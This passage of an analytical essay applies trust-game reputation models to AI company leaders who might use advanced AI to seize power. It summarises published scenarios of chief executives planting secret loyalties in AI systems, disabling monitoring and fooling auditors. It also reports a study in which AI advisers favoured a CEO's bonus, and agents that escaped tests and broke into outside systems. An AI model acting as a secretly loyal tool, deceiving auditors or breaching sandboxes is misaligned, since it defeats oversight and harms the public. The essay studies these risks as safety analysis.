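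The prize was also small. By Ferraz and Finan's estimate, a mayor in a last term stole about US$55,000 more than one in a first term, from federal transfers that averaged about US$2 million. In their model, a larger prize makes a corrupt politician less willing to hold off stealing in the first term. The mayors could not use the money to stay in power. Successors took over on schedule, and prosecutors could still pursue the mayors. A person who gained control of advanced AI might be able to prevent both.

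## What does the model predict for the head of an AI company near a decisive moment?

Several researchers have described how the head of an AI company could use advanced AI to seize power that others could not take back. Applying the reputation models to such a leader is an inference, as are the calculations below, which adapt Kreps and Wilson's argument to a trust game whose last round matters far more than the others.

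### How a leader could take power

Even dictators need soldiers to fight, civil servants to carry out orders and workers to keep the economy going, and any of them can refuse. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), from the Oxford research group Forethought, argues that AI systems more capable than top human experts could remove this dependence. Such systems would be far beyond those of 2025, but Forethought thinks they could plausibly arrive within five or ten years.

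A leader could openly make an AI workforce loyal to one person. A leader could also train AI systems that appear to serve the public while secretly advancing the leader's interests, as a human spy would. And a few people could keep the most capable systems to themselves and use them to plan strategy, design weapons or break into computers. Forethought thinks the greatest danger lies in combining these methods, and describes how a company head could do it:

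1. The leader replaces the company's engineers with AI systems that follow the leader's instructions.
2. The leader orders those systems to make the next generation secretly loyal. No other human needs to know.
3. Each generation passes the loyalty on to its successor.
4. The armed forces adopt weapons and robots that run on these systems, and the leader orders them to stage a coup.

The leader would not need to control the whole military. Coups have succeeded with only a few battalions when those battalions could keep other forces from intervening.

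The AI Futures Project, which writes forecasts and scenarios about AI, tells a similar story in more detail in *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world*. The founder of a fictional company, OpenBrain, wants a grand future for humanity but also likes being in control. By July 2027 the company's AI systems do most of its software research, and he expects the government to step in soon. He would not dare ask an engineer to make the systems secretly loyal to him. But he has a version of the AI that never refuses a request and keeps no record of conversations, so he asks it instead.

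In August he orders it to go ahead. He tells a few submissive employees that he is investigating spies, and they give him the access he still lacks. He uses it to disable the monitoring, and copies of his AI assistant then alter the training of the company's next system to make it loyal to him. He plans to decide later whether to use that loyalty. The government then sets up an oversight committee and takes away his special access, but the systems it oversees already serve him. With their help he gets rid of rival companies, wins over the public and becomes the real power behind the president.

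The team's guesses for the probability that a CEO uses AI to become dictator range from 2% to 20%, on the condition that humanity avoids a takeover by AI systems themselves. Including small groups of plotters would raise them. The scenario rests on four assumptions:

- Developers can give AI systems the goals they intend.
- Nobody can reliably check what goals a system has.
- One company is far ahead of the others.
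- Its CEO is hungry for power.

The AI Futures Project admits that the first two are in tension and that the first may well be false.

Tom Davidson, a Forethought researcher, gave a different estimate in a 2025 podcast interview, AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*. He put the chance of an AI-enabled coup in the United States, by either a company or the head of state, at about 10%, and called the number "very made up". He reasoned that a coup needs perhaps two steps, each with a chance of about 40%. An executive would have to do something as egregious as inserting a secret loyalty before others had put checks in place, and the plan would then have to work.

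Each of these figures combines a leader's willingness to take power with the opportunity to do so, whereas a prior in the reputation models covers only willingness. A 10% chance of a coup is therefore compatible with most leaders being strategic, if few of them ever get a real opportunity.

### The trust game inside a company

The parts of the trust game correspond to those of an AI company as follows.

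| In the trust game | In an AI company |
|---|---|
| Player | The company's leader |
| Outsiders | Board, staff, investors, government and public |
| Round | An occasion when outsiders could withhold power or resources from the leader |
| Honouring trust | Using the power as agreed and leaving outsiders able to withdraw it |
| Abusing trust in an ordinary round | Breaking a safety promise, hiding what a system can do, disabling a safeguard |
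| Abusing trust in the last round | Using advanced AI to take power that nobody can take back |
| Committed type | A leader who would give up control even if it were safe to keep it |
| Strategic type | A leader who honours trust only while that pays better than abusing it |

Each group of outsiders can withhold cooperation in a different way. A board can dismiss the leader, staff can resign or raise the alarm, and investors can decline to fund the next system. A government can demand audits or buy from someone else, and the public can press for laws. Treating them all as a single series of short-run players is a simplification.

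A leader can sincerely expect to behave well and still count as strategic, if a clear opportunity to seize power would change their mind. Forethought suggests that many people might think about seizing power only if they found themselves with such an opportunity. There is some historical evidence that this type is not rare. In an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Davidson argued for taking the danger seriously partly because military coups have been common when people could get away with them. But neither army officers who stage coups nor company founders are a random sample of people.

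The game ends when the leader no longer needs outsiders' trust. A corrupt mayor in a last term has only a few years to steal before leaving office, but Forethought thinks a leader who succeeded in a coup could keep power indefinitely by having AI systems defend it. The last round therefore offers a much larger prize than any earlier one, and there is no later round in which others could punish the winner. The calculations assume that everyone knows how many rounds remain, although nobody knows in advance when a decisive moment will come.

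### When the last round matters most

In the earlier version of the trust game, outsiders lost as much from abuse as they gained from honourable conduct, so their trust threshold was 50% in every round. Suppose this still holds in ordinary rounds, but in the last round outsiders lose 99 times as much from abuse as they gain from honourable conduct. They should then trust the leader in that round only if the chance of honourable conduct is at least 99%.

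Only a committed leader honours trust in the last round, so a leader needs a reputation of 99% to be trusted then. Suppose the leader's reputation is *p* with two rounds left. Honouring trust must raise it to 99% for outsiders to trust the leader in the last round. By Bayes' rule, this requires the overall chance that the leader honours trust to be *p*/0.99. Outsiders trust the leader if that chance is at least 50%, so *p* must be at least 0.5 × 0.99, or 49.5%. With three rounds left, the requirement is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.99, or about 25%. In general, the reputation a leader needs is the product of the trust thresholds of all the remaining rounds.

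For the leader, honouring trust earns 1 in every round. Abusing it earns 2 in an ordinary round and 100 in the last one. With a prior of 10%, play runs like this for a leader whom outsiders have trusted so far and who has always honoured that trust:

| Rounds left | Reputation | Reputation needed | Needed if all rounds had equal stakes | Chance that outsiders trust | Chance that a strategic leader honours the trust |
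|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 or more | 10% | 3.1% or less | 1.6% or less | 100% | 100% |
| 5 | 10% | 6.2% | 3.1% | 100% | 79% |
| 4 | 12.4% | 12.4% | 6.25% | 50% | 43% |
| 3 | 24.8% | 24.8% | 12.5% | 50% | 34% |
| 2 | 49.5% | 49.5% | 25% | 50% | 1% |
| 1 | 99% | 99% | 50% | 1% | 0% |

The first possible abuse comes with five rounds left instead of four. A larger final stake can add at most one round, because a trust threshold cannot exceed 100%. At 100%, the last round would not change the product, which would then include one fewer ordinary round. At a prior of 1%, the end phase lasts eight rounds instead of seven.

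The larger change is in the second-to-last round, when a strategic leader whom outsiders still trust honours that trust only about 1% of the time. Outsiders will trust a leader in the last round only if they are nearly certain the leader is principled. Honouring their trust in the round before can make them that certain only if almost every strategic leader would have betrayed it. Strategic leaders who are trusted that long therefore almost always reveal themselves before the last round, while the damage is still limited.

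They do so because outsiders rarely trust the leader in the last round. If outsiders trusted the leader then more than 1% of the time, a strategic leader would expect more than 1 point from the prize of 100, and would behave well in the round before. Outsiders have to trust the leader less often as the prize grows, so with a prize of 1,000 the chance would have to fall to 0.1%.

Outsiders refuse even a committed leader half the time when four, three or two rounds are left, and 99% of the time in the last round. Only one committed leader in 800 would be allowed to hold decisive power, although all of them would use it well. About half of strategic leaders abuse trust in an ordinary round, and outsiders refuse nearly all the rest before they do anything wrong.

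Stakes may also rise gradually as AI systems become more capable. Suppose the thresholds in the last six rounds are 50%, 60%, 70%, 80%, 90% and 99%, and the threshold in every earlier round is 50%. With a 10% prior, trust is then certain only until seven rounds from the end. When thresholds are this high, each good act raises a leader's reputation by less, so the leader needs more rounds to build the reputation required in the last one.

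### A prize that waits until the end

All of this assumes that outsiders can refuse in the last round. Suppose instead that a leader who has not been caught abusing trust by then has a 5% chance of gaining decisive power even if nobody agrees. With two rounds left, a strategic leader gets 2 points for abusing trust now, or an expected 1 + 0.05 × 100 = 6 points for honouring it and waiting. Waiting is better in this round and in every earlier one.

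The end phase then disappears. Both types of leader behave perfectly until the last round, so outsiders trust them in every ordinary round and learn nothing about which type they face. The leader's reputation is still 10% when the decisive moment arrives, so outsiders refuse to trust the leader if they can.

| Can outsiders refuse in the last round? | Strategic leader's conduct before then | Chance that the leader takes the prize |
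|---|---|---|
| Always | Increasing abuse from five rounds out | Almost zero |
| 95% of the time | Perfect | 4.5% |
| Never | Perfect | 90% |

The chances in the last column follow from the 10% prior, under which nine leaders in ten are strategic. An ability to refuse that works 95% of the time still prevents most of the harm, but it removes the early warning, because a strategic leader behaves perfectly in the meantime if the chance of getting the prize without permission is above 1%. A very large prize thus encourages good conduct while the leader waits for it.

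### A prize that a leader can take early

Now suppose the leader can seize the prize in any round without permission. Seizing it today earns 100. Honouring trust earns 1 today, and 100 next round if the opportunity is still there. A strategic leader waits only if the opportunity is at least 99% likely to survive. A leader who sees even a 2% chance of losing it seizes the prize at the first opportunity.

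Attempts can fail, though the chance of success may be growing. Davidson told AXRP that secret loyalties would be very hard to hide in today's unreliable systems. Someone could find an old version years later, apply a better test and expose the plot. He thinks that until quite late, even a willing leader may keep concluding that they would probably get caught.

Suppose an attempt has a 50% chance of success today and a 90% chance next round, and failure earns nothing. Acting now is worth 50 points, and waiting is worth 1 + 90*s*, where *s* is the chance that the opportunity survives. The leader waits if *s* is above 54%. Once the chance of success stops rising, at 90%, the leader waits only if *s* is about 99% or more. Fear of exposure can therefore keep a strategic leader honest for a long time, but only while the chance of success keeps rising or the opportunity is very likely to survive.

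In the AI Futures Project's scenario, the CEO acts when officials call for more oversight, because he thinks he is losing his chance. If he thought the government had a 60% chance of taking away his access before the next round, waiting would be worth 37 points and acting now 50. Warning of oversight months before imposing it could therefore make the abuse happen sooner. This is a reason to put checks in place early and quickly, while an attempt would still probably fail.

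A leader might also fear the AI systems themselves. From the outside, a system loyal to the CEO looks the same as one that is using him and will later turn on him. The AI Futures Project thinks a CEO might need to be unreasonably confident to take the risk. Daniel Filan, AXRP's host, suggested that even a one in 20 chance of disaster should deter someone with a comfortable life. Davidson replied that a company willing to release a system has already accepted some risk of this kind, and that making the system secretly loyal might not add much. He agreed that spreading the system faster to stage a coup would increase that risk.

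At a 5% risk of disaster, the prize is worth 0.95 × 100 points minus 5% of the loss from a disaster. That is less than the 1 point from honest conduct only if the loss is greater than 1,880 points. The risk would therefore deter only a leader who thinks a disaster is more than about 19 times as bad as absolute power is good. A leader who cares little about other people might not think it is that bad.

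### What outsiders would see

If a leader has to wait for the prize, the reputation model predicts good conduct until near the end. Strategic and committed leaders would both keep their promises, submit to audits and publish their safety rules while the decisive moment was far off. A long record of such behaviour would be valuable because people would have been treated honestly for all those years, but it would be almost no evidence of what the leader would do at the end. In the table, whether the leader honours ten or fifty rounds before the last five, their reputation is left at 10%.

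Davidson thinks it quite likely that company leaders will use their influence over AI to gain a little more power for themselves, and less likely that one will decide to do something egregious. In the simple model, by contrast, small abuses should be rare because any abuse destroys a reputation at once. But if outsiders overlook small abuses, a strategic leader can commit them and still have the chance of a larger gain later.

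As the last rounds approached, boards, governments and employees would ask for stronger checks on leaders who had done nothing wrong, because a good record would no longer be enough to reassure them. A leader might take this as an insult, but outsiders in the model are not reacting to bad behaviour, and their growing suspicion is not evidence that the leader has changed.

Only committed leaders would show restraint at the end. The laboratory estimate of 10% to 40% comes from small temptations, and someone who resists those may not resist large ones. Suppose 10% of leaders would resist any temptation, another 20% would resist ordinary ones but not the last, and the rest are strategic throughout. Even if every strategic leader had been exposed, only a third of those with a clean record would be safe to trust. A clean record in ordinary rounds could then never justify the 99% confidence that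 the last round requires.

A leader's conduct would become informative only when the leader gave up something that a strategic leader would want to keep. A strategic leader loses little by agreeing to an audit they can cancel, but could lose the whole prize by giving another body a permanent power to block the use of the company's most capable systems. A leader who did this early, while still able to avoid it, would give outsiders better evidence than years of kept promises. The evidence would be imperfect, since a strategic leader who thought the prize unlikely might accept the same limit in return for trust or money.

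### Can outsiders still refuse?

The predictions about caution matter only if somebody can act on them. Davidson told AXRP that AI company CEOs face few effective checks in practice. Outside the leadership, employees probably know the most, and their refusal would probably matter soonest. Davidson pointed out that a company could not simply tell its staff it was planning a coup and ask them to keep quiet, because people talk.

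Forethought describes how a leader could stop needing other people's cooperation. If the leader replaces an engineer with an obedient AI system, the trust game loses the round in which the engineer could have refused. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, employees could have refused to give the CEO access, but they believed his story about spies and so did not know what they were deciding.

AI systems may favour the person they report to even without an order. *Loyalty Capture* (So and Imas, 2026) tested eight AI systems from different companies on budget decisions at a fictional firm, whose CEO would earn a $250,000 bonus if operating income reached $9.8 million. In some trials the forecast fell $30,000 short, so cutting a $75,000 research programme or an $80,000 marketing campaign would secure the bonus but sacrifice long-term value. Every system had instructions to be objective, which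 differed only in two sentences stating whether the system reported to the CEO, the board or an outside auditor.

When the bonus was at stake, systems reporting to the CEO recommended cutting 8.1 percentage points more of the budget than when it was safe. The increase was 3.5 points for systems reporting to the board and 4.3 for those reporting to the auditor. Spending on equipment, which did not affect the bonus, showed no such effect. In a follow-up test with four systems, the increase was 12.2 points when the bonus went to the system's supervisor and 4.2 when it went to another executive.

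This is modest evidence. The gap between the CEO and the auditor is 3.8 points, with a one-sided p-value of 0.065, and three of the eight systems showed no significant effect. The systems were not the most capable ones in 2026, and So and Imas chose them partly because they expected some to respond more than others. Trimming a budget is also very different from helping to overthrow a government. But a board that relied on such systems for advice might receive recommendations that favoured the CEO, which would give it less reason to refuse the CEO anything.

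Developers can also train AI systems to follow the law and refuse to help anyone, including senior executives, get around security or insert secret loyalties, as Forethought recommends. Independent auditors would check the systems for hidden loyalties, and armed forces would buy from several companies. Davidson thinks two companies would provide much of the benefit, because each could test the other's systems. One company's AI could control a military robot while another's could shut it down.

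A determined leader could remove some of these safeguards. Forethought answers that a leader acting alone cannot remove others, such as government oversight or technically enforced contract terms. In the trust game, even a removable safeguard is useful if the leader has to remove it in public, because the attempt creates a new round in which outsiders can see what the leader does and still say no. Outsiders get no such round if the leader can switch the safeguard off in secret, as the fictional CEO did with the monitoring.

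The timing of safeguards matters as much as their design. Forethought wants them in place by the time AI systems can meaningfully help with a coup. The AI Futures Project wants tamper-proof oversight of everyone at the leading companies, including the CEO, by the time AI systems can hide their goals and pass them on to their successors. In its scenario, the government eventually gets a vote on the company's decisions and rival companies get to audit its AI, but the auditors find nothing because the system is by then capable enough to deceive them.

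## How well does the model fit AI company leaders, and what does their conduct show?

The trust game has one leader, outsiders who see what the leader does, and an ending whose timing everyone knows in advance. Real AI companies differ on all three points. Some differences make outsiders safer than the game implies, and others leave them with less warning.

### Nobody agrees which round is last

Outsiders in the model grow cautious because they can count the remaining rounds, which outsiders can't do with AI. According to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, when OpenAI released its GPT-6 Astra model in September 2026, its leaders spoke openly of the arrival of artificial general intelligence. OpenAI defines this as AI that can outperform humans at most economically valuable work, which is far less than a power that nobody can take back.

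Doubt about the length of a game can help cooperation, but AI company leaders have less of this doubt than outsiders do. Days after releasing Astra, OpenAI revealed that a more powerful, unreleased model had produced a proof for one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics. A leader may therefore learn that a decisive moment is close while outsiders think it is years away. Suppose outsiders see a 10% chance that the leader is principled and believe that 20 rounds remain, but the leader knows that this is the last. They trust the leader without hesitation, and there is a 90% chance that the leader is strategic and abuses that trust.

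Perhaps the leader doesn't know either, and recognises the decisive round only when it arrives. A strategic leader then behaves well until that round. Suppose outsiders gain 1 from honourable conduct and lose 99 from abuse in the decisive round, and each round has a chance *h* of being decisive. If outsiders think there is a 10% chance that the leader is principled, trusting the leader for a round is worth 1 − 90*h* on average. They should therefore refuse once *h* exceeds about 1.1%, even though the leader has done nothing wrong and they have had no warning from the start of an end phase.

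### A company is many people

Boards, executives and staff all shape a company's decisions, and they disagree. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, resigned and wrote that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. Axios reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly supported him. Hubinger also said he believed the company was trying its best.

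This variety protects outsiders when a plan needs many people's help. If 10 people must each agree to an abuse, and each has an independent 10% chance of refusing on principle, the chance that at least one refuses is 65%. With 20 people, it is 88%. A leader can weaken this protection by deceiving staff or replacing them with AI systems.

People also inherit promises they did not make. The blogger thezvi notes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Holden Karnofsky, who advocated the 2026 rewriting of Anthropic's main safety policy, was not at the company when it made the commitments that the new version abandoned. Competition may also weaken commitments without any change of staff. A company can keep the safety practices that are easy to follow and drop those that slow it down, while everyone there sincerely believes that each decision was responsible. The company then acts like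 a strategic player even if few of its people are strategic.

### Governments may act before any company can

testdrivenzen, who posts on the internet forum LessWrong, thinks that people who work on AI make a common mistake by treating governments as scenery in a game between companies. The winning company would have to stop everyone else on Earth from building AI irresponsibly. That would mean gaining control of every government, and testdrivenzen sees no reason to think that governments would allow it.

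This is a good argument against an open bid for power, but it is weaker against the secret routes in the previous section, where the armed forces adopt the company's systems themselves. In the model, an alert government raises the chance that outsiders can refuse in the last round, which lowers the danger without changing the leader's motives. A government can also be the danger. A reader of the AI Futures Project's scenario asks what would happen if the AI were secretly loyal to the president rather than to a chief executive. The same trust game would then apply to the president.

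In 2026 the United States government showed little interest in restraining companies. Axios quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying "We can't pause", arguing that China would not.

### Abuse may stay hidden

The simple trust game assumes that outsiders see every abuse, but even clumsy, accidental intrusions can escape notice. In the summer of 2026, models from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into outside organisations' systems during testing, and some of those organisations never noticed, according to PYMNTS's *AI Giants Sign White House's Safety Pact With No Penalties Attached*.

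Outsiders don't need perfect monitoring to deter a strategic leader. Suppose a leader would gain one point now from abuse, but would lose 50 points over the remaining rounds if outsiders stopped trusting them. A 2% chance of discovery is then enough. If only two points remain to lose, the chance must be 50%. Monitoring that works well for years can therefore become too weak near the end, even if it hasn't got any worse. It doesn't deter a leader who expects to be discovered only after the decisive moment.

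### A leader may change, or may seize power on principle

In the model, a player's type is fixed before the first round. Real people can change their values, especially as they gain power. Suppose outsiders are certain today that a leader would give up control, but there is a 5% chance each year that the leader becomes someone who would not. After ten years, outsiders should be only about 60% confident that the leader would still give up control. For their confidence to stay above 99% for five years, the yearly chance of change would have to be about 0.2% or less. Old evidence of good character therefore loses value with time, even if nothing contradicts it.

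A leader may also be committed to something other than giving up control. As testdrivenzen observes, AI researchers often join particular companies because they see them as the "good guys" and want them to win. A leader who believed this strongly enough about their own company might take control to keep it from somebody worse. Such a leader would keep promises, turn down money and accept delays, because none of these means giving up the goal.

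A leader who would take decisive power for what they consider a good end can pass a test that every strategic leader fails. Suppose 10% of leaders would give up decisive power, 5% would take it for such an end, and the rest are strategic. If every strategic leader failed tests that required sacrifice, one in three of those who passed would still take power. The two kinds of principled leader differ only in whether they would give up control, so outsiders can tell them apart only by asking them to do so.

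### Cheap and costly signals

An action is a cheap signal if a strategic leader would certainly have done the same. By Bayes' rule, a cheap signal cannot raise an observer's estimate that the leader would give up control. A costly signal is an action that a strategic leader would lose too much by copying. An action can be expensive without being a costly signal. For example, recalling a dangerous product costs a great deal, but a selfish manager would also do it to avoid a larger loss.

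The strength of the evidence is how many times as likely an act is from a leader who would give up control as from a strategic one. The table starts from an estimated 10% chance that a leader would give up control and treats each act as independent evidence.

| Ratio | Estimate after one such act | Acts needed to reach 99% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | no number is enough |
| 1.25 | 12% | 31 |
| 2 | 18% | 10 |
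| 10 | 53% | 3 |

A ratio below 1 lowers the estimate, so an act that a strategic leader is twice as likely to take as a principled one reduces 10% to about 5%. The ratios below are rough judgements of how informative each act is, not estimates of how principled any particular person is. Most of the cases concern safety promises, which show whether a company accepts limits that put it at a disadvantage. That is only indirect evidence of what its leader would do with decisive power.

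### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the company promised to stop developing and deploying models if it could not put adequate protections in place before the models reached the next level of dangerous capability. Eleven other companies later adopted similar frameworks. On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy with a version without the pledge.

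Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons:

- The capability thresholds turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, but this did not show that the risk was high.
- The political climate had turned against regulation, so the thresholds had not prompted governments to act.
- One company might be unable to provide the strongest protections alone. The RAND Corporation had described security against the most capable states as "currently not possible".

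Williams and Freund add a reason from the new policy itself. The old rules rewarded Anthropic for not declaring that a model had crossed a threshold, because a declaration would have triggered expensive protections or a pause. Futurism quotes Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, telling *TIME* more bluntly that it made little sense to make commitments alone "if competitors are blazing ahead".

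The change damaged Anthropic's reputation somewhat and let it avoid a possible pause. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of the AI companies, said he would have felt betrayed if he had ever believed in the policy. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a LessWrong discussion, includes his remark and a reply asking where he had called the policy empty beforehand. The question is fair, because a prediction made in advance is better evidence of insight than one recalled afterwards.

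Karnofsky defends Anthropic in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* by arguing that it could always revise the policy and had warned that it might do so if rivals did not make similar commitments. He concedes that people could easily have thought the company was binding itself. The warning also grew broader. According to Williams and Freund, the first version mentioned only an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless rival about to cause a global catastrophe. The second allowed Anthropic to lower its protections if another developer was about to pass a threshold without equivalent protections.

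A strategic leader would very probably have dropped the pledge, since a pause was becoming more likely and more expensive. A leader who would give up control might have dropped it too, believing that a pause by one company would only hand the lead to a less careful one. Anthropic kept its existing protections, promised risk reports every three to six months, and announced the change openly when it could have used the exception quietly. If a leader who would give up control were two thirds as likely as a strategic one to make this change, an observer's estimate of the chance that the leader would give up control would fall from 10% to about 7%. Williams and Freund already thought it unlikely that Anthropic would pause, and observers who shared that view should lower their estimates less.

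The greater loss to outsiders was the evidence the pledge could have given them later. A company that reached a threshold and really stopped would have done something that a strategic leader would be strongly tempted to avoid. Without the pledge, going ahead breaks no promise, so leaders may never face that test.

### OpenAI pauses training and holds back a model

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an American AI company. OpenAI then paused parts of its development of new models. In September, according to the *Wall Street Journal*, it also shelved the release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model over safety concerns.

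These decisions slowed OpenAI in a close race. It also began searching its old records for similar incidents. The search cost more than US$500,000 a day and occupied about 7,000 specialised processors, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. The company told the inquiry that the share of its computing power devoted to alignment had risen to a "low double-digit percentage".

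OpenAI says the technology had outrun its safeguards. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep growing at full speed for much longer. Coxon criticised OpenAI and Anthropic for still racing towards AI that improves itself, and pausing part of the work does not change that.

Most strategic leaders would also have paused after their agents had attacked another company. Prothom Alo's *Anthropic CEO urges AI companies to slow model development* notes that both OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares to the public. Another attack could have frightened investors and invited regulation. Shelving a model is slightly better evidence of principle, because if only the company knew about the problem, it could have released the model and hoped that nobody else would find out. A likelihood ratio of 1.25 for the two decisions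 together seems generous, and it would raise a 10% estimate that a leader is principled to 12%.

### OpenAI reports a breach late

Another OpenAI agent, working on a question about medical spending, broke into a statistics website run by Australia's public health insurer, Medicare, on 19 June 2026. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) sets out a timeline from documents that the government tabled in parliament on 23 November. The documents show that OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August. The company did not tell the Australian government until 10 September, 83 days after the breach and 29 days after that record. Its email went to an address meant for tip-offs from the public, and nobody saw it until the next day. The news took nine days to reach the prime minister's office.

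Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised to a parliamentary inquiry on 6 October. He said the company had wanted to understand the facts first and had learned that it is better to share even partial information. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026), he promised to report future breaches immediately and supported a law requiring such reports. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said he was deeply disappointed by the delay. Jo Briskey, who chairs the inquiry, called the incident "utterly unacceptable".

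OpenAI's late report led to an apology, a government task force and probably stricter rules. Reporting promptly would have harmed the company less. Most strategic leaders would have delayed, but so might a well-meaning company that was sorting through billions of agent runs. Kwon also agreed that nobody might have discovered the breach if OpenAI had not reported it, and the company has notified more than 100 organisations of similar incidents. Staying silent about all of them would have been riskier than staying silent about one, since any leak would have exposed the rest. Together, the delay and the disclosure should lower an estimate of 10% by about one percentage point at most.

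The case is better evidence about monitoring than about motives. An agent that was not trying to hide broke into a government website, and even its maker may not have noticed for almost two months. Someone who wanted to conceal an abuse could presumably do so for longer.

### A White House accord without penalties

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as voluntary. Signatories agree to four layers of control, which Business Standard's *US AI accord* lists:

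1. The company monitors its models' abilities and behaviour, and prevents them from breaking into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that the monitoring works.
3. An outside auditor or evaluator checks it again.
4. An independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure that the company fixes any problems.

A truly independent board committee could restrain a chief executive, so the design has some value. But the accord carries no penalties, and PYMNTS notes that companies need not publish their audit results. Business Standard adds that it establishes no common auditor or testing method. In a column whose headline refers to a "giant loophole", Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who audits the auditors. The question is a good one, although she runs a firm that sells AI assurance and would benefit from stricter requirements.

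Signing required almost nothing of the companies, and refusing would have looked bad, so an unprincipled leader was about as likely to sign as a principled one. The likelihood ratio is therefore about 1, and an estimated 10% chance that a leader is principled stays at 10%. All six signed the same document, so a signature cannot distinguish one leader from another. If some signatories later hire strict auditors and publish unwelcome findings while others do not, that difference will be evidence of which leaders are principled.

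### Evaluators inside the companies

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September 2026. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* summarises its proposals: independent evaluators would work inside AI companies with the same access as employees, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits, and governments would then seek agreements with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed to the first on its own, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, publicly promised that his company would do the same.

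The two leaders' promises committed them to little at first, because nobody had yet written the terms. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reported that, according to people familiar with the talks, on 5 October both companies were still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. Both had already publicly endorsed editorial independence. Anthropic replied that the report did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said that it wanted only to remove confidential information. The companies were concerned that evaluators might pass trade secrets to rivals, which would worry any company, whatever its leader's motives.

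Anthropic's first choice of evaluator also drew criticism. It named Accenture, a consulting firm that already ran a joint business group with it, and said it would pay for the work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that a group of evaluators had published an open letter against such commercial ties. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, Anthropic's own earlier proposal for regulation would have required companies to hire at least one evaluator with no financial ties to them.

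By mid-October Anthropic had agreed to a more demanding arrangement, giving six researchers from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, company laptops, office space and access to internal tools. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, Anthropic gave up the right to block what METR publishes. It can ask METR to remove only certain kinds of information, such as customer data and details of how its models are built, and METR can tell the public about the removals and whether it thinks they were justified. Other evaluators work on weaker terms, and those at the lowest level need Anthropic's permission to publish.

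The main practical objection is that the team is too small. Anthropic compared the arrangement to the way regulators place inspectors in large banks. Jacob Krell, a security specialist quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, replied, "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab", and said that banks get whole teams of examiners.

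OpenAI followed on 16 November with agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of groups but argues that the terms fall short of Altman's pledge, because each group gets only the access its own evaluation needs. Apollo will have six people inside the company for four months. OpenAI may remove confidential details from Apollo's reports, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently, but it may say when OpenAI has declined to confirm something.

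A strategic leader would be uncomfortable with the METR arrangement, since the researchers might find and publish something damaging. But it is voluntary, brings good publicity, and carries little risk if there is nothing to find yet. A likelihood ratio of 1.5 would raise the estimated chance that a leader is principled from 10% to 14%. OpenAI's narrower terms perhaps justify a ratio of 1.2, which would raise it to 12%. Ending either arrangement would also be informative, because the company would have to do it publicly.

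Apollo will check whether training encouraged OpenAI's models to work against their developer's intentions, whether the models do so in tests or internal use, and whether monitors could detect any plan to do so. A model secretly loyal to a company's leader could pass such checks, because it would be doing what a developer intended. Apollo's access to training data and records of changes might still reveal that loyalty, but Apollo has not agreed to look for it.

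### Asking for a law

In November, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that a federal AI law should include risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, limits on how fast AI can improve itself, and control of the overall pace of development. He also wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws, and companies that comply to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness. He says that Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission, and that it would stop if it concluded that AI could not be built safely.

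Outsiders could have checked the old pledge against published thresholds, although the thresholds were ambiguous. A promise to stop depends entirely on what the company's leaders believe, so outsiders cannot tell whether the condition has been met. The blogger thezvi similarly complains in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that he finds no explanation of why Anthropic would notice that it could not build AI safely and then stop. He also thinks Anthropic sometimes does the right thing when that hurts it in the short term, and sometimes does not.

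Supporting a law could be a costly signal, because a company cannot cancel a law as it can a policy. But a law that binds every company also removes the disadvantage of acting alone, which was Anthropic's reason for giving up its pledge in February, so a strategic leader might prefer it to unilateral restraint. A company also risks little by announcing support for a law until legislators vote on a particular bill. In a post on X that Axios quotes, Alex Bores, a New York legislator, wrote that technology companies have a long history of saying one thing while paying lobbyists to do the opposite. He pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in Massachusetts and other states. OpenAI's head of strategic futures, Dean Ball, said he would prefer to have a policy on reporting serious incidents and that the lack of one was the big issue.

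An outline for a law therefore warrants a likelihood ratio only slightly above 1, which raises an estimate of 10% to about 11%. The ratio would be much higher if a company supported a specific bill that let an independent body block the use of the company's most capable systems, and kept supporting it while the company's lobbyists could still have stopped it.
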